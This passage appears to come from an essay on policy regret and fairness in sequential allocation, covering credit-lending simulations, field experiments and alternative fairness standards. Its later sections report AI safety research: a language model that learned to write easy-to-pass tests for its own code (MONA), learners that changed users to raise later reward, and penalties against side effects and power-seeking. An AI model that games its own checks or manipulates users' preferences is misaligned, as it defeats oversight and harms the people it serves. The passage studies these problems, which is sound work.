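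If the reward is instead the change due to each loan, the curves mostly fall and the greedy rule should be close to optimal, so SPO has little room to improve on it. SPO's clear lead is therefore another sign that the rewards are totals. The bank's version is harder to interpret. Its curves fall almost everywhere, but total profit would rise for as long as the bank found applicants with a repayment probability above 0.8. This suggests either that such applicants were scarce or that the reward there was the profit on each loan.

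Whichever definition applies, the curves get their shape because the bank lends to the highest scorers first. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018), the source of the credit model, proves that with this ordering, the total change in a group's mean score is a concave function of the share of the group that receives loans. In the simulation, a loan to one person doesn't make anyone else in the group more likely to repay, and the bank runs out of good applicants. In the city example, by contrast, early grants are supposed to make a community better at using later ones. The credit test shows that SPO can handle curves derived from real scores, but it gives no evidence that communities develop along single-peaked curves.

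The bank also has less need to experiment than the city. It must know the applicants' scores to sort them. If it knows the repayment rate at each score too, it can calculate every group's expected curve before making any loans.

### Long-run effects in live systems

Field experiments can show whether the problem policy regret addresses exists outside simulations. Huang, Reiley and Riabov (2018) report one on Pandora, an internet radio service, in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*. They randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine groups that heard different amounts of advertising. The highest group heard more than twice as many adverts as the lowest, and listeners stayed in the same group for 21 months. More advertising reduced listening, and the effect was about three times as large as a one-month experiment would have found.

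A manager who relied on the one-month result would have seen the extra advertising revenue straight away but missed two thirds of the loss in listening. The design also resembles the comparison behind policy regret, because each group's amount of advertising stayed constant throughout, so its listening reflected the history that policy had produced. A short test mostly measures how people respond to a new policy after a long history under the old one.

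A randomised experiment with over 1,500 members of a St. Louis credit union casts doubt on the fixed score changes in the credit simulation. The members were interested in a credit-builder loan, a small loan whose proceeds the lender holds back while the borrower makes the payments. The researchers randomly varied what members had to do to get the loan, so that one group took it up more often than the other. On average, the loan had no detectable effect on credit scores. Members with no other loans at the start did better with it, and those who already had loans did worse. A model that adds 75 points for every repaid loan cannot represent this difference because it leaves out the effect of a new loan on a borrower's other debts.

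Neither experiment tested SPO or measured policy regret. Pandora's listeners each received a fixed amount of advertising, and no algorithm was learning how to allocate ads. Lindner and colleagues tested SPO only in simulations, so their results cannot show how it would perform for an actual bank or city.

Policy regret is also hard to measure in a live system, because it depends on what the best plan would have achieved. In a simulation, the researchers know every curve and can compute that plan, although Lindner and colleagues note that doing so takes a lot of computation in some cases. Pandora could estimate the results of nine policies because it had millions of listeners to divide among them. A city with five communities has only one of each, so once it has funded them in one order, it cannot observe how they would have developed under another.

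## Whether low policy regret means fair treatment and no harmful side effects

Lindner and colleagues defend policy regret on moral as well as practical grounds. They argue that lowering it makes an allocation fairer, and in their credit test they call it a "measure of long-term disparity".

### The fitness argument

Lindner and colleagues start from the city planner who neglects poorer communities by relying on last year's returns. They argue that an acceptable allocation must consider what each community could eventually do with the money. They appeal to the "fitness argument" about justice, that resources should go to those who will use them best.

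They add in footnotes that need and rights should come before fitness in many domains, and that fitness may only become relevant once every community has a reasonable minimum budget. They also say their model would apply equally well if needs or entitlements changed with each allocation.

Within the model, an algorithm has linear policy regret if it keeps neglecting a community whose returns level off higher than all the others', however poor that community was at first. Low policy regret therefore protects that community, but not the one with the second-highest potential.

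### When the best plan funds a single community

Proposition 1 of Heidari and colleagues, discussed earlier, shows that choosing a single arm is the best plan when every curve rises. This matters for fairness in a way that Lindner and colleagues do not discuss. They describe the goal as funding communities "in proportion to their relative potential", which can conflict sharply with choosing a single arm.

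Suppose the n-th grant to one community yields 0.80n/(n + 10) and the n-th grant to another yields 0.79n/(n + 10). The curves have the same shape and level off at 0.80 and 0.79. With 100 grants to give, funding in proportion to potential gives each community about 50. The possible allocations compare as follows.

| Grants to the first and second community | Total reward | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|
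| 100 and 0 (the best plan) | 61.2 | 0 |
| 0 and 100 | 60.4 | 0.8 |
| 75 and 25 (SPO's choice without noise) | 53.4 | 7.8 |
| 50 and 50 | 51.7 | 9.5 |

The proportional split has the highest regret of the four. Even giving everything to the slightly weaker community does far better, because returns rise as a community receives more grants, and a split leaves both communities at lower returns. In the even split, the last grant to the first community returns 0.667 and the last grant to the second returns 0.658. Moving the second community's 50 grants to the first would replace returns of at most 0.658 with returns of at least 0.667.

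SPO gives the second community 25 grants only because it needs that many to rule the community out. The proportional rule's policy regret remains linear over a longer horizon, because its regret per decision tends to 0.005, the difference between 0.80 and the average of 0.80 and 0.79. Any algorithm with sub-linear policy regret must let the second community's share of grants shrink towards zero.

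The best plan also creates a large disparity. A first grant would return 0.073 in one community and 0.072 in the other. After 100 grants, a grant returns 0.73 in the first community and still only 0.072 in the second. Policy regret is zero throughout because it adds up rewards across communities without comparing them.

When every reward curve falls, the best plan always takes the highest reward currently on offer, so it moves to another community once returns in the first have dropped far enough. Suppose there are 100 grants to give, and returns start at 0.80 in one community and 0.79 in another and fall by 0.005 with each grant. The best plan then gives 51 grants to the first community and 49 to the second. But if the second community starts at 0.30, it gets nothing, because the hundredth grant to the first still returns 0.305. A poorer community therefore benefits only if returns in the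 richer one fall far enough before the grants run out.

When curves rise and then fall, the best plan at moderate horizons may fund several communities up to their peaks. Over very long horizons, funding only the community with the highest asymptote is enough, so if two communities share that asymptote, an algorithm can ignore one of them forever and still have sub-linear regret.

### Other standards of fairness over time

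One alternative is to judge each decision by present merit. *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) calls an algorithm fair if, with high probability, it never gives one arm a higher chance of selection than another whose expected reward in that round is higher. An algorithm given the expected rewards could meet this condition without losing reward by always choosing the best arm. A learning algorithm loses reward because it has to give arms the same chance of selection until it has evidence that their expected rewards differ. With k arms of fixed average reward, a fair algorithm may need on the order of k³ rounds before its regret per round starts to improve, compared with k rounds without the fairness condition. For ten arms, that is 1,000 rounds instead of 10, ignoring constants.

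Lindner and colleagues contrast this short-term standard with their own, and Patil and colleagues criticise it for favouring those who are gifted early over late bloomers. However, the rule of Joseph and colleagues only slows investment in late bloomers and does not forbid it. The rule permits equal chances, so when there are two communities, a planner may still give a weak but promising one up to half of the grants.

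Liu and colleagues studied two other common rules for lending, which compare groups directly. One requires equal approval rates across groups, and the other requires equal approval rates among people who would repay. Both can raise the disadvantaged group's average credit score, leave it unchanged or lower it. A bank that only maximises profit never lowers it, under the mild assumption that lending stops being profitable before it stops helping borrowers, which holds in the credit model described earlier. To equalise approval rates, however, the bank may have to lend to people with a repayment probability of 0.5, who lose 37.5 points on average.

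This result supports Lindner and colleagues' criticism of judging fairness at a single point in time, but it doesn't support policy regret in particular. Liu and colleagues model a single round of lending, and their own alternative is to maximise the disadvantaged group's score directly while limiting the bank's loss of profit.

In *Bandit Learning with Delayed Impact of Actions*, Tang, Ho and Liu (2020) let the institution choose a split among groups in every round. Each group's reward depends on a weighted average of its past shares, with recent shares counting most, so a neglected group can deteriorate. They measure regret against the best fixed split and prove that the best achievable rate is of order KT^(2/3) for K groups and T rounds, up to logarithmic factors. Fairness is optional in their model and takes the form of a limit on the gap between groups in some chosen measure of well-being.

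Patil and colleagues get a kind of fairness without any such limit, because their algorithm keeps returning to an arm until the arm stops improving. If an arm was still rising at its last pull, the algorithm's estimate of the total reward it could have produced grows with the square of the number of pulls credited to it. No arm's actual total can grow faster than in proportion to its number of pulls, so the neglected arm eventually has the highest estimate and is pulled again. Given enough time, every arm therefore gets arbitrarily close to its asymptote.

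Equal turns would achieve that too, but with the worse competitive ratio described earlier. The guarantee about potential is weaker than it sounds because it sets no deadline. SPO also meets it on rising curves, because its initial phase alone gives every arm log T pulls. The guarantee removes only the part of a disparity that comes from lack of opportunity, so communities with potentials of 0.8 and 0.2 would still end up 0.6 apart.

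### Explicit constraints on long-term disparity

A planner who cares about the gap between groups can include it directly in the problem. In *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (2023), Yin, Raab and colleagues maximise total reward subject to a limit on total disparity, in a population whose response to decisions the algorithm has to learn. The algorithm's regret and excess disparity both grow only with the square root of the number of episodes, under a linearity assumption that the researchers admit may fail in practice. In simulations, the algorithm gave up immediate reward to move both groups towards high qualification rates. However, the limit applies to a sum over episodes, so an unusually equal episode can offset an unequal one without helping the people the unequal one affected. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) instead requires the constraint to hold at every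 step.

The cost of such constraints depends heavily on the time horizon. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, limit the difference between two groups' mean scores. In a single round, a strict limit can eliminate nearly all of the decision-maker's profit, even when the groups' score distributions are almost identical. Over many rounds, the loss can shrink or disappear if the decision-maker invests in people who are unprofitable now but likely to improve, such as the borrower with a repayment probability of 0.75 in the credit model. In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, this investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more than a policy that maximised immediate profit.

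The theorems assume that the permitted gap is wide enough for the lender to turn people down when it expects a loan would both lose money and harm them. They also concern averages, as Jabbari and Wang note, so they do not cover individuals or subgroups. A more serious obstacle for the city is that giving a grant to one community means denying it to another, whereas the lender can select everyone who qualifies. Jabbari and Wang leave limited resources to future work, so their result does not remove the conflict in the example with 0.80 and 0.79.

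Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, also find that the usual trade-off between fairness and the lender's loss can disappear. They compare lending policies that look equally defensible on existing data, where more fairness always means a higher loss for the lender. After deployment, a fairer policy can be at least as good for both sides and better for one. When fairness is measured by how the worse-off group fares, this happens if a borderline applicant from the disadvantaged group would cost the lender less after being accepted than after being rejected. The model again has no fixed budget.

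Another option is to change the regret measure. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (2025) replaces the plain average of rewards over rounds with averages that give more weight to the worst rounds. Stricter versions need much longer horizons, and regret cannot tend to zero under the strictest, which counts only the worst round. These averages protect the people served in each round, but they would not help a community that is never served, because none of the rounds include it.

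### Effects outside the reward

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change an agent makes to the world that its objective does not include. Yin and colleagues use the term more loosely for the effects of decisions on later decision problems. Policy regret includes those effects if they change later rewards, and omits everything else. A grant that brings prosperity but pollutes a river has the same policy regret as one that brings only prosperity, unless the reward accounts for the pollution.

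The reward can also improve because something has got worse. Tang and colleagues give the example of a police department that maximises the number of crimes it catches, while noting that real departments have other goals. Suppose districts A and B both have a crime rate of 0.60 without patrols. Full patrols would reduce it to 0.20 in A but only to 0.59 in B. Under their formula, the best fixed split sends about 2 per cent of patrols to A, because patrols there leave fewer crimes to catch. With that split, the department has no regret, and crime stays at about 0.59 in both districts.

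Valdrighi and colleagues identify a similar problem in lending. Suppose a lender wants to classify applicants correctly and counts each error of either kind as 1. An applicant has a repayment probability of 0.5, which stays the same if they repay a loan and falls to 0.3 if they default. A loan then harms the applicant by lowering that probability to 0.4 on average, but it benefits the lender by reducing its expected future error from 0.5 to 0.4, because a person who is likely to default is easier to classify.

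Penalties for side effects discourage such changes without the designer having to list each one. The agent maximises its task reward minus a multiple of the distance between the actual world and a baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues examined the choice of baseline in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018). If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has reason to stop other people from making changes, such as eating their lunch. If it is the world in which the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. For example, after saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, it can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the agent. They therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. Their distance measure, relative reachability, is the average reduction, across all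 possible states, in how easily the agent can reach each one compared with the baseline.

In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli measure distance using a set of other goals the agent might have had. For each goal, they compare how well the agent could pursue it after the action and after doing nothing, then add up the absolute differences. Both gains and losses in ability therefore count, which discourages the agent from acquiring power it does not need for its task.

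Lindner and colleagues do not discuss these penalties. Policy regret compares the algorithm with the best plan, while the penalties compare it with inaction. Neither detects the neglect of the second community in the example above. That community ends where inaction would have left it, so its neglect adds nothing to a side-effect penalty. The first community's growth, however, is a large and irreversible change, and a penalty on all such changes would discourage the investment that policy regret encourages. A planner worried about both neglect and side effects would need a fairness constraint as well as a penalty.

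### Incentives to change people

Recommender systems raise a harder problem because they can change the user whose response defines the reward. In Lindner and colleagues' simulation, the reward is engagement and the user's underlying preferences stay constant. Their bandit model lets a reward curve rise for any reason, including a change in those preferences.

Suppose that arms A and B from the earlier example are two kinds of video. A always yields a reward of 0.5, while B's reward starts at 0.07 and rises towards 0.8 because repeated viewing changes what the user wants. Over 100 rounds, SPO shows B 95 times. The greedy rule shows B five times and changes the user's tastes little, but its policy regret is more than ten times SPO's. Policy regret is the same whether B is a course in music appreciation or a stream of conspiracy theories.

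Some safety researchers instead want agents to have no incentive to produce such changes. A system that predicts what users will click can do well by learning about its users or by making them more predictable, and its designers may want only the first. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested learners that were meant to maximize only the current round's reward, giving them an action that lowers reward now and raises it in the next round. Some learners took that action anyway when an outer training process selected among them on longer-run performance. Krueger and colleagues propose rotating learners among groups of users, so that no learner benefits from the changes it has caused.

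External regret doesn't reward an algorithm for improving later payoffs. That is a defect in the city example, where the planner wants communities to develop, but it may be an advantage when improving payoffs means changing someone's preferences. Even so, an algorithm with no incentive to change people can still change them by accident, as the planner who relies on last year's returns does.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) asks which preferences should count when a system can alter them. In the video example, SPO's choices are worth a total of 60 by the user's tastes at each moment, but only about 9 by the tastes the user started with. Showing A every time is worth 50 by those initial tastes. The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious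 to be useful.

*MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking*, published in 2025 by Farquhar, Varma, Lindner and colleagues, describes a method that limits an agent's planning by training it on each step separately. The reward for a step includes an overseer's judgement of how useful that step will be later, but not the consequences that actually follow. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training over both steps taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. MONA removed this incentive because success in the second step did not count towards the reward for the first.

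In the city example, MONA would train an algorithm on officials' forecasts of what each grant will achieve. The algorithm could still invest in a poor community if the officials expected that community to grow. If they overlooked a community that would grow, SPO is designed to learn this from later returns, but MONA would not. The two papers deal with different dangers, and neither is presented as a judgment of the other. The contrast between policy regret and these methods follows from their definitions. Krueger, Carroll, Farquhar and their co-authors do not draw it.

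### How far a better reward could help

A defender of policy regret can reply that most of these objections are about the reward. A city that counts pollution as a cost will have high regret if it pollutes, and a police department that counts crimes prevented will send its patrols to district A. The same reply works for the two communities with potentials of 0.80 and 0.79. Suppose the city values the square root of each community's total benefit, so that a further gain counts for more when a community has had little. The reward for a grant is then the increase in that square root. This reward still depends only on the community's own number of grants, as the model requires, and the best plan becomes 50 grants each.

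In that version, the fairness comes from the city's choice of reward, and policy regret measures how well an algorithm performs on that reward. Some standards can't be built into the reward this way. A limit on the gap between two communities, like Jabbari and Wang's, has to be a separate constraint because the gap depends on the grants to both.

If the recommender were scored on a measure of the user's welfare instead of engagement, it would no longer be rewarded for showing videos that users watch more and more but wish they had never started. The designer would still have to decide whether to define welfare by the preferences the user had before the recommendations or by those the user has afterwards.
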